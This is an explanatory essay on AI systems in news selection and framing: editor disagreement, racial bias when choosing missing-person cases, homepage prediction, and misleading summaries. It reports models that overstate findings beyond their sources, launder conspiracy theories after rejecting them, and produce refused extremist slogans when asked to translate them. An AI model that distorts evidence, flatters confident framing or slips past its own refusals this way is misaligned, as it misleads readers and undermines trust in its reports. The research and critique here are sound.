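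### If editors disagree, can a model be wrong?

The human raters barely agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 across the pairs of researchers, even though they shared a beat and had worked on the criteria together. Kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement, so their ratings may have been closer than it suggests. The paper doesn't report how often they came within one point of each other, which would have been the natural comparison for the models.

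Professional editors also differ widely in their judgements. For *Public Service Algorithm*, a European Broadcasting Union study, Mel and Noir (2025) asked editors at European public broadcasters to score 30 articles on four values. One of these was diversity, meaning coverage of under-reported communities. On a scale that went up to 5, one editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2.

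These results suggest an argument that would excuse AI systems almost completely. If the standard for newsworthiness is what competent editors would choose, and those editors disagree, there is no single right answer. A model that departs from one editor's choice may have made the choice another editor would have made, and nobody can show that it was wrong.

The argument is right about close calls. If two good editors would score a lead 3 and 4, a model's 4 is no error, and exact agreement with either of them is a poor measure of its judgement. But much more agreement exists than the comparison of individuals suggests. The average of a panel can be stable even when its members differ, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If the scores of any two editors have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k editors is

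k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two editors' scores is 0.2, the average of three editors' scores has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of fifteen has 0.79. The reliability of Mel and Noir's panel ranged from 0.75 for how forward-looking an article was to 0.94 for in-depth analysis. Their editors also disagreed less about articles with very low scores. A model can therefore fail by choosing a story that a panel would consistently reject. For example, an editor who ranks a school chess result above a chlorine leak has made a mistake, even if her colleagues would disagree about how to rank the budget and a road closure.

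Editors can also defend a choice and change their minds. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A morning news conference can do the same for editors when one explains why the bus route should lead the site, another objects, and both choose a little differently the next day.

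A language model can also give reasons, and Mel and Noir had their models write a rationale before each score. The rationale may not be the real cause of the score, but human reasons have the same weakness, as Mr Gates showed when he rejected one cardinal's complaint three times on different grounds. The more important difference is that colleagues can hold an editor to her earlier reasons when a similar story arrives. A model starts afresh with each story unless somebody changes its instructions, in which case that person is exercising the editorial judgement.

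The case for letting AI systems choose news is weakest when one system chooses for many newsrooms. Suppose each editor has a 30% chance of running a worthwhile but unobvious story. If 20 editors decide independently, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. If all 20 follow one system that is also 30% likely to choose the story, the chance is only 30%. The average judgement is equally good in both cases, but in the second the story usually goes unreported. Disagreement among editors is therefore useful, and a system that removes it does harm even when each of its choices is defensible.

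Real editors are less independent than this. The Iowa newspapers, for example, copied the Associated Press's mix of stories. Different AI models aren't fully independent either. In Mel and Noir's study, six of the eight models put the same article in their top five, though the editors did not. Only one model chose the article the editors ranked fifth. Using several models would restore some variety, but perhaps less than their number suggests.

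### Missing people and the word "Black"

Some tests don't require editors to agree. A researcher can change a detail and see whether the model's choices change when they shouldn't, or in a way they shouldn't.

American news organisations have long given far more attention to missing white women and girls than to other missing people, a habit that the journalist Gwen Ifill called "missing white woman syndrome". *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models trained on decades of news would reproduce it.

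Researchers told eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, to act as the assignment editor of a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, a model read 20 fictional missing-person cases and picked a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender to the cases at random, so the circumstances of a disappearance could not explain a preference for one group.

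Seven of the eight models chose people labelled "Black" substantially more often than people labelled "white". GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two groups almost equally. When the researchers added other groups, people labelled "Latino" generally came second and those labelled "Asian" last.

Then they removed the labels and gave the missing people names that Americans associate with a particular group. Most of the preference disappeared, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large still slightly favoured names associated with Black people. When a case had both a name and a label, the strong preference returned.

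Long and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they tried to train prejudice out of their models. The models may also have associated the label with a greater risk of harm. The result for names doesn't show which explanation is right, because it's unclear whether the models failed to infer race from a name or inferred it but didn't use it.

These models would treat two identical missing-person cases differently depending on whether the police had written "Black" in the notice or only given a name. An editor could defend giving missing Black people extra coverage to remedy years of neglect, but could not easily defend this inconsistency. Even editors who disagree about which cases to cover would consider it a fault.

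The models also differed where journalists might expect them to agree. Children made up about 75% of Claude's choices and about 25% of o3-mini's. GPT-4o almost never chose anyone aged 65 or over. Signs of foul play, which often draw reporters to a case, made little difference to any of the models. About 60% of the people they chose were female, which could reflect either bias or a reasonable view of who is in more danger. A newspaper that switched from one company's model to another's could end up searching for different people without anyone deciding to.

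In a later poster, Long and colleagues report that most newer models still clearly favoured cases with a Black missing person, though the effect was again much weaker when only names indicated race. The size of the bias changed depending on whether the instructions asked for equal treatment, the promotion of social justice or adherence to journalistic principles. In the earlier paper, changing the wording of the prompt had made almost no difference. Explicit instructions about fairness may therefore affect the bias more than rewording a general brief does.

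Neither experiment tested human editors on the same cases, so the results can't show whether the models were more biased than a real newsroom. But they do suggest that a newsroom could, as a simple precaution, remove race from the text before a system ranks the cases and restore it afterwards, because only the published appeal needs a physical description.

### Looking for one news value at a time

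A developer can have a model look for separate news values, such as timeliness or the involvement of powerful people, instead of asking it for a single score. An editor can then decide how much each value counts, and could see why a story ranked highly.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for News Values Analysis*, Cheema, Azimi and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models to mark passages in 20 articles that showed any of four news values. With no examples in the prompt, no model scored an F1 above 0.42 on any value. With two examples, the best model, Qwen2, did considerably better.

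| News value | Qwen2's F1 against annotator 1 | Against annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful people or organisations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Geographical closeness | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Timeliness | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The same answers on timeliness score fairly well or rather poorly depending on which annotator's labels are treated as correct. Agreement between the two annotators averaged a kappa of 0.41 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 across articles, so breaking newsworthiness into parts evidently doesn't remove the disagreement about it. Both annotators had a background in computer science, and experienced journalists might have agreed more.

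Some news values are much easier to detect than others. Andersen (2025), in *The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values*, trained small language models on about 59,000 ratings that Claude had given to sentences from Danish news. The models did best on unexpectedness and impact. They did worst on eliteness (high status or fame) and also struggled with negativity and closeness to the audience.

Andersen then masked the words of each sentence one by one to see which affected the classifier's result. Its detection of unexpectedness often depended on a single word, such as the Danish for "surprising", "suddenly" or "conversely". Its evidence for status was spread over many words, because status depends on who somebody is and how the writer presents them. The classifier also had only 12 examples to learn from for one kind of elite, so part of the difficulty with status may come from the data and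 not the concept.

Words that signal surprise can mislead a classifier. One detected surprise in a sentence reporting that the Zimbabwean writer Tsitsi Dangarembga "was not surprised" by a verdict. A more basic problem is that a story can be surprising without containing any word for surprise. On the morning after a heavy snow forecast, "Both schools are open" is news because parents expected the opposite, but the sentence doesn't mention that expectation. A press officer can also write "unprecedented" in every release, so a newsroom that ranked stories with such a classifier would favour the people who write most excitedly about themselves.

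### Learning from front pages

Researchers can train a model on editors' past decisions instead of describing newsworthiness to it. A news site's homepage is a public record of thousands of these decisions, since editors give more space or a higher position to the stories they value most.

Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025), in *NewsHomepages*, collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 homepages. They trained a separate small model for each of 31 outlets to predict, from the text of two neighbouring stories, which one the editors had made more prominent. In a sample of 13 outlets, accuracy ranged from 57% to 82%, with 70% for the Wall Street Journal. Guessing on evenly balanced pairs would give 50%.

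These scores may overstate how much the models learned about news. The model for the right-wing site Breitbart had an accuracy of 69% but an F1 of only 0.23, which suggests that it got most of its accuracy by repeating the more common answer. The models also used each story's homepage text. Editors often give prominent stories a longer headline and summary, so a model can learn to associate longer text with prominence without learning anything about news. This may help explain why the best model for the New York Times reached an F1 of 0.93 when predicting which story took up more space, but only 0.75 when position counted as well.

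Welsh and colleagues used each outlet's model to rank other outlets' stories. Unexpectedly, the models for Breitbart and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones produced some of the most similar rankings. The two outlets cover very different subjects, but their editors may prefer the same kind of story.

In a 2026 study, Spangher and colleagues went further by searching for giveaways such as text length and removing their effect. They studied 42 kinds of human choice, from awards for fiction to which stories news sites put on their homepages and which press releases journalists turned into articles. To measure how much of each kind of choice people could express in words, they compared two predictors for every task. One used written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The other learned directly from the texts and past decisions, and could pick up patterns nobody had described.

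They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a chosen item above a rejected one, a measure known as AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable judgement that the written criteria captured is then

(AUC of written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

In journalism, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable judgement. For example, the share would be exactly 85% if a trained model had an AUC of 0.80 and the written criteria had an AUC of 0.755, because the model would be 0.30 above the chance level of 0.5 and the criteria 0.255 above it. In creative writing and academic peer review, written criteria missed more than a third of the predictable judgement.

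The 85% leaves out everything that neither predictor could foresee, which may include the day's competing stories, an editor's mood and chance. It is therefore not the share of front-page decisions that an AI system with good instructions makes correctly. If editors' choices were mostly unpredictable, written criteria could capture nearly all of the predictable part and still be wrong much of the time.

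The figure also seems to conflict with the results of Hagar and colleagues, whose written criteria worked poorly, but they used only four, which they wrote by hand. Spangher and colleagues used software that analysed past decisions, proposed large numbers of criteria and tested each one, and then trained a model to weigh them. On one of their fiction tasks, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.67. So it may be possible to put most of an editor's predictable judgement into words, but not in a prompt that she writes quickly.

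A BBC article headlined "Aphantasia: A life without mental images" was one of the texts that scored highly with the trained models but not under the written criteria. Two people examined such texts from across the tasks and often found them clear, novel or built around a twist. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before automating a task, and leaving the decision to people if the gap stays large. By that advice, sorting press releases suits automation better than judging short stories does, provided the newsroom is content to repeat its past choices.

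### Whose idea of journalism

A small outlet that can't train its own model will probably use a general one, which has its own tendencies. In *Going with the Mainstream*, Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026) studied which journalists GPT-4o most resembles. They gave it 39 questions about the role of journalists, ethics and the nature of truth, taken from an international survey called the Worlds of Journalism Study. They compared its answers with those of 3,677 journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany.

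Overall, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of political centrists, full-time staff and people whose employers had a background in television. They were further from those of right-leaning journalists, part-timers and people without a degree. Among the three countries, they best matched the answers of journalists in Germany. The differences were often modest: in Britain, on a scale where 1 means identical answers, GPT-4o's similarity was 0.80 to left-leaning journalists, 0.77 to centrists and 0.75 to right-leaning ones.

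GPT-4o gave almost the same answers each time, and the measure compares them with the full spread of a group's answers. A group whose members agree with each other will therefore tend to score higher than a divided group with the same average view. German journalists may be closer to GPT-4o partly because their own answers varied less.

Kang and colleagues don't claim that these answers predict how the model would handle a story, and Long's experiment gives a good reason for caution. The models in that experiment did the opposite of favoring missing white women, which is the preference someone would have predicted just from knowing that they had learned from American news. An editor has to test a model on front-page decisions to find out what it will put on a front page.

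### Choosing the angle

After choosing a story, a journalist has to decide what it is about. Suppose a waterworks operator sends a press release praising its staff for their quick response to the chlorine leak. The obvious angle is the quick response. A good reporter might instead ask when anyone last inspected the tank, which means finding a source the press release doesn't mention.

In 2024, Alexander Spangher and colleagues compared articles that language models wrote from press releases with professional journalists' coverage of the same releases. The two sets of articles differed in angle, facts used and narrative focus, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025). In the benchmark itself, systems that chose evidence more like the journalists' did not necessarily write better articles. Agreement with journalists about sources is therefore a weak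 guide to a story's quality, much as agreement about scores was a weak guide to which leads were worth pursuing.

More recent systems, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, seem to have the same difficulty. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes Data2Story, which turns data into illustrated articles. The paper compares 18 Data2Story articles with human ones on the same material, from sources including The Economist and the visual-essay site The Pudding. The system reliably picked up the easy, predictable angles. It had more trouble reproducing the human author's narrative from beginning to end, even though it had access to the human article and cited it in 14 of the 18 cases. A different narrative isn't necessarily worse, but a system that keeps to predictable angles even with the human article available is unlikely to find the uninspected tank without help.

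### Newsrooms that let AI rank stories

News organisations have begun with tasks in which an editor sees the system's suggestions before readers do. In *Can Large Language Models Support Editors Pick Related News Articles?*, Mahmood, Elahi and colleagues (2024) used data from the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, whose editors choose the related stories shown with an article. In their design, GPT-4o-mini draws up a shortlist and an editor checks it. They found the shortlists effective. A bad suggestion takes an editor only a few seconds to deal with.

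The European Broadcasting Union has a more ambitious plan for its project A European Perspective, through which members share about 2,000 new stories a day, far more than any editor can read. Mel and Noir intend their system to score every incoming story on the four public-service values, so that editors can set a minimum score and choose from the stories that meet it.

In their test, the two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each picked four of the editors' top five articles out of 30. The three weakest picked two. Choosing at random would give an average of less than one, so even the weakest models did better than that, but with only 30 articles, the models' ranking could easily change in a second test. The researchers had also translated every article into English, which may have removed local meanings that the original editors would have noticed.

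A minimum score, unlike a shortlist of related articles, risks discarding stories that no editor has seen. If editors see only the top 100 stories of the day, no one looks at the other 1,900. Mel and Noir found that the models often gave lower scores than the editors for diversity, possibly because they missed signs of it that the text didn't spell out. A fixed minimum could then filter out some of the stories about under-reported communities that the criterion was supposed to promote. Lowering the minimum would help if the models marked all such stories down equally, but not if they missed some of them completely. To find out, an editor would have to go through the rejected stories at the end of the day, as Mr Gates did in 1949.

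## Context and framing: when true statements mislead

Suppose a small town had two burglaries last year and three this year. The headline "Burglaries up 50%" would pass any test of factual accuracy, but people who read it may buy an alarm because of a single extra break-in.

### One extra burglary

The headline leaves out the two counts and the fact that small counts vary a lot from year to year. If burglaries happen at random and the town's underlying rate stays at 2.5 a year, the count will still rise in about four years out of ten. A reporter who adds "from two to three" lets readers work most of this out for themselves.

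Even when an article is missing no facts, an editor still has to choose how to frame it. If burglaries rose from two to three, the headline could be "Burglaries up 50%" or "One more burglary than last year". Both are true, but people who read only the headline would come away with very different impressions.

The headline "Burglaries soar in crime-hit town" would be editorialising if the source were a police spreadsheet. "Soar" and "crime-hit" are the writer's opinions, and a reader could easily mistake them for the police's.

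False balance means presenting two views as evenly matched when the evidence favours one. Say a police statistician thinks one extra burglary means nothing, and an alarm salesman thinks a crime wave has begun. An article that gives each of them a paragraph and leaves readers to decide may contain no errors or loaded adjectives, but it still misleads. The reporter could leave the salesman out. But if half the town already believes him, she should include his claim and explain why it is weak.

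### Why omissions get past a fact-check

An editor can check a false statement by comparing it with the evidence, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. If an assistant condenses an article containing 60 facts into five sentences with one fact each, the editor has five statements to verify and 55 missing facts to consider, nearly all of which the reader can do without. To spot the omission that matters, she has to know the subject and guess what a reader will conclude without the missing fact, which may not even be in the article.

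ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source it cited. But only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a conclusion, so the relevant share is 25 out of 29 (86%), not 25 out of 219 (11%). The 29 may not be typical of the rest, but the answer would lead most readers to think that climate change rarely makes such events worse, when the evidence points the other way.

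The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), which catalogues the faults that journalists found in the EBU's tests. In another case, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on President Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the American vice-president, JD Vance. Copilot described the operation to recover the Bayesian, a yacht that sank off Sicily, but left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had seriously delayed the work. The people most likely to ask an assistant about these stories are those who haven't followed them, and they are less likely to notice what is missing.

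### Gemini's answer about Elon Musk's salute

At a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Elon Musk put his hand to his chest and then thrust out his right arm. On 4 June, Radio France asked Gemini whether this had been a Nazi salute and told it to use Radio France sources. The EBU reproduced the answer, two short paragraphs that contain most of the faults discussed in this section.

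Gemini's main source was "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. Gemini quoted a lewd joke about Musk's arm as though it were testimony and did not mention that the programme was a comedy. It also changed the tense of a quotation and added the words "no, no". The link meant for the segment led to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer.

Gemini then stated that the gesture was part of Musk's "appeals" to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracy theorist communities. It attributed this to a Wikipedia page but gave no link. The page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and cites a paywalled article in Le Monde, so a reader without a subscription could not find out whose opinion it was.

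The Radio France journalist who rated the answer wrote that it had "zero context, nothing". Musk had rejected the accusation. Some historians of fascism called the gesture a Nazi salute, while the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, called it awkward. If the answer had included those facts and described what Musk did, readers could have formed their own view.

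A sentence-by-sentence check would have caught the altered quotation and the bad link. It would probably have missed the bigger fault, which was treating the satirist's joke about Musk's arm as evidence, because the joke was in the source.

Other broadcasters received different faulty answers to the same question. Perplexity gave the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO a link to De Speld, a satirical news site, again without a warning. It told the Georgian broadcaster GPB that GPB's website had no information about a salute, and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not made one. Copilot implied to the German broadcaster ZDF that the reaction to the gesture had led Musk to resign as Trump's adviser, but offered no evidence. A filter that recognised satire would have prevented the two failures involving De Speld, but not the other two.

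### Opinion, tone and unearned certainty

Yezza and colleagues sort such failures into types. These are the ones that concern context, opinion and tone, apart from missing facts:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing viewpoint | Copilot cited an article about a Czech radio debate and gave only one side's view |
| Irrelevant material | ChatGPT answered a Ukrainian broadcaster's question about why eastern Germany votes for the AfD, a far-right party, with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv |
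| Opinion presented as fact | Copilot repeated a politician's praise for NATO's security guarantees in its own voice |
| Opinion attributed to the wrong party | Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the "critics" of Viktor Orbán |
| Editorialisation | ChatGPT called Trump's way of setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word |
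| Inappropriate tone | Gemini told NOS that Türkiye's status in the EU was too widely known to need a link |
| Overconfident tone | ChatGPT declared in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics |

Presenting opinion as fact may be the hardest of these to avoid in a short answer. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that they were equivalent to those of America's trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted. A phrase like "the White House says" is easy to cut from a summary because the sentence still reads well without it, but the disputed claim is then presented as fact.

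Some of the catalogue's examples are debatable. One that it lists under editorialisation is Gemini's statement that slowing climate change requires a drastic and rapid cut in emissions. Gemini was wrong to attribute this vaguely to the German broadcaster ARD, but the statement is closer to settled science than to opinion. An assistant that presented it as one side of an argument would create false balance.

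Framing can also depend on who is asking. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that he had, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to VRT in Belgium was that his main target was the European Union. These are different products, so the difference may not be due to who asked. Local newspapers also emphasise what affects their readers, but this emphasis misleads when people in each country conclude that the dispute is mostly about them.

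### Rejecting a conspiracy theory and then crediting it

On 22 July 2011, the far-right extremist Anders Behring Breivik bombed the government quarter in Oslo and then attacked a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He killed 77 people, most of them teenagers. Fifteen years later, two Norwegian companies tested how chatbots handle conspiracy theories about the attacks. Factiverse builds software for detecting false claims, and Revontulet, whose founder survived the attacks, tracks extremism. *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) summarises the companies' full report, *Right facts, wrong framing*.

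Revontulet's analysts wrote 104 prompts in Norwegian and 104 in English. Some were neutral questions, while others used role-play or contained a false premise. Factiverse gave them to nine models and collected 5,616 responses, or three per prompt from each model. Two AI graders, one from xAI and one from OpenAI, judged whether each response met a criterion written for that prompt.

Accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 did worst. Most of the time the models got the basic facts right and debunked the conspiracy theories. But several then weakened the debunking by bringing a theory's logic back in softer language, for example by crediting the "legitimate concerns" behind it. The researchers call this pattern "reject-then-launder".

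In one test with a leading question, Llama replied that it was "essential to consider the context and implications of such a claim". Grok wrote that nationalist perspectives "correctly identify selective application of collective blame". Claude Sonnet 5, given the same prompt, answered that it was not a fair point and that Breivik had killed 77 people. Llama's reply is only evasive, but Grok's endorses the nationalist view with the word "correctly". Both replies contain little that a fact-checker could look up. According to Jordaan, the full report calls this the hardest failure to catch because the model seems to have done the right thing.

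The models were much better at refusing blunt requests, such as one for a tribute to the attacker, than at detecting a conspiratorial assumption in an ordinary question. Several failed to correct a false claim that the attacker had never had ties to a political party. Some that refused to write an extremist slogan produced the same text when asked to translate it, especially in Norwegian.

The ranking supports only limited conclusions. The two graders' scores differed by as much as 17 percentage points, more than half the gap between the best model and the worst, and both graders came from companies whose own models were in the test. The accuracy figures also count factual errors and bad framing together, so they don't show how common laundering is. People checked the prompts with the highest failure rates by hand, but the companies have not released the full dataset.

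Some statements are also harder to judge because they give necessary context in one answer and mislead in another. Concern about immigration is a legitimate subject in an answer about Norwegian immigration policy, which would lack context without it. In an answer about whether a mass murderer had a point, mentioning it makes his ideology look more respectable. A grader therefore needs to look at the question as well as the answer.

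The test used separate prompts, but people can also lead a chatbot towards a view over a long conversation. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, describes simulated conversations that moved gradually from curiosity about extremist ideas towards approval of them. More than half of the mainstream models clearly challenged or redirected harmful framing, but about one response in 30 was high-risk. AI companions, designed to build a relationship with the user, were riskier than general-purpose chatbots and more likely to offer uncritical validation.

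### False balance by design

AI systems can also mislead people when they are reluctant to take sides. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) studied how an older generation of chatbots responded to people who were curious about conspiracy theories. National Herald's *Chatbots found to fuel conspiracy theories despite safety guardrails, study warns* reports that nearly all the chatbots firmly rejected theories with racist or antisemitic elements, such as the false claim linking Israel to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they often set unsupported claims beside established facts when discussing the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and several were willing to speculate about the CIA or the mafia. The researchers call this "bothsidesing". How firmly the chatbots rejected a theory seems to have depended more on how offensive it was than on how weak the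 evidence for it was.

The version of a model can matter as much as the company behind it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) describes tests, run between October 2025 and February 2026, in which models from four companies rated the credibility of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Grok's Fast versions, which most users of the social network X get by default, consistently gave scores of 70 to 75, two to five times as high as those from all the other models.

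In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times began adding AI-written "Insights" to opinion pieces, in a format that built in false balance. Each labelled the article's political position, summarised its argument and listed different views. The newspaper's journalists did not review them before publication. One of the first columns to get them was by Gustavo Arellano, about the centenary of a vote that removed Ku Klux Klan members from the city council of Anaheim, California. The list of different views included a statement that some local histories had presented the Klan of the 1920s as a response by white Protestants to social change rather than as an explicitly hateful movement. After an outcry, the newspaper removed the Insights from the column.

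Arellano himself said the AI had got this right, because people in the area had played down the Klan for a century. The sentence could have been useful context within the column about how a community remembers its past, but it looked like a defence of the Klan when it appeared in a list of opposing views.

The fault lay in the format, so better facts would not have solved the problem. A tool that must find another side to every opinion piece will find one even for a piece against the Klan. Some columns, such as those on housing density or a local tax, do leave out a strong opposing case, and a list of other views could help their readers. Somebody has to decide which columns need such a list, but the newspaper had automated it without keeping an editor to make that decision.

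### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Science reporting gives researchers a good way to measure distortion, because they can compare a summary with a paper that states its own limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of articles and abstracts from leading journals. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim:

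- dropping the numbers or limits, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general
- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces"
- turning a finding into a recommendation

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarised it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the trial's length, the dose and the comparison with a placebo.

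The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of the newer models' summaries of them, that contain at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. The last column gives the results when the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
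| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models overgeneralise more, and DeepSeek much more. Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess at the reason. They also suggest that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a precise, hedged one.

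They report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the threshold. It produced broad conclusions in 40 cases. ChatGPT-4.5 produced them in 41, and its difference from the abstracts was statistically significant.

The measure is also rather strict about grammar. For the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that changed the past tense to the present, probably because the other kinds of broad claim are nearly always in the present tense too. A summary that changes "was associated with" to "is associated with" therefore counts the same as the one about dulaglutide, though many science editors would accept the change of tense.

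A newer study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), avoids this problem by comparing the strength of a claim with the evidence for it. It examined AI systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. "Smoothing" is when a report draws a firmer conclusion than its own sources allow. The study's method is also a practical way to look for omissions. One AI agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a claim, and a second searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. A third model groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

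On the largest of four sets of research questions, 27% of the claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, meaning they were smoothed enough to mislead. The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful family in the earlier study and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o one of the least, so advice about which company's model to trust goes out of date quickly. These percentages are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a claim. The questions were also academic rather than about the news.

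Part of the cause is that the systems opened few of the pages they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, opened 19%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in the search results, which for Luna had a median length of 585 characters. Qualifications tend to come further down the page. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section.

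Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the full text or only the instructions helped much less. The instructions didn't backfire as Peters and Chin-Yee's had, perhaps because a model can act on "match the claim to the evidence" but not on "don't be inaccurate", which doesn't specify what to change.

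### A few words on a phone

The shorter a summary is, the more likely it is to leave out a necessary word. In late 2024, Apple introduced a feature that used AI to condense a stack of iPhone notifications into a line or two, shown under the logo of the app that had sent them. In December, iPhones showed a summary under the BBC's name that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York, had shot himself. The BBC complained.

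Another summary, of New York Times notifications, read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In January 2025, hours before Luke Littler played in the final of the world darts championship, a summary of BBC notifications stated that he had won it. He did win that evening, but nobody could have known the result when the summary appeared.

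Unlike the burglary headline, these alerts were plainly false, but both resulted from shortening text. A notification is already a summary of a headline, which is a summary of an article. Apple's software shortened the notification again without access to the article, when there were few words it could safely cut.

Apple first promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. In mid-January 2025, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and extended this to all users later that month. It also put the remaining summaries in italics. When it brought news summaries back later that year, users had to opt in, and Apple warned that the summaries might change the meaning of the original headlines, which left users to check for errors themselves.

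Google has gone further with Discover, the feed of articles on many phones. In December 2025, the technology site The Verge reported that Google was replacing some publishers' headlines there with very short AI-written ones. One of them, "Steam Machine price revealed", appeared above an article about a games console whose maker had not revealed its price. Google called this a small experiment, but in January 2026 it told The Verge that AI headlines were now a feature of Discover and that users were satisfied with them. It also said that each headline was for a topic covered by several sites and was not a rewrite of one site's headline. Readers are unlikely to see that difference when the headline appears above a single publisher's article and photograph.

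Publishers can lose trust over errors they didn't make. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

All headlines leave things out, so the amount of missing information is a poor measure of harm. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that what matters is whether the reader can recover it. Their subject is scientific literature, but the test works for news too. Someone who taps on "Burglaries up 50%" can find the two counts in the second paragraph. Someone who only glances at the headline on a locked phone won't see them, and Gemini's answer to Radio France gave readers nowhere to find what it had left out.

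### Human headlines distort too

AI systems sometimes repeat distortions that people introduced. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as saying "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the invented quotation probably came from them.

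Scientists overgeneralise as well. Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 108 of their 200 original abstracts, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals but only 20 of the 100 medical ones. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had 33 more broad conclusions than the originals, and 30 of the 33 came from the medical abstracts, so the model added them mostly where the scientists had been careful.

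In the same study, Peters and Chin-Yee compared expert and AI summaries of 100 medical articles. The expert summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors, and the AI summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek.

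Odds exaggerate the difference if people read them as percentages. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 68% of the AI summaries did, which is still a large gap. But the experts were doctors' colleagues who didn't need to attract clicks, and they may have kept to the past tense partly because medical journals prefer it. The models might well have been more cautious than a university press office or a tabloid, which have much more reason to seek attention.

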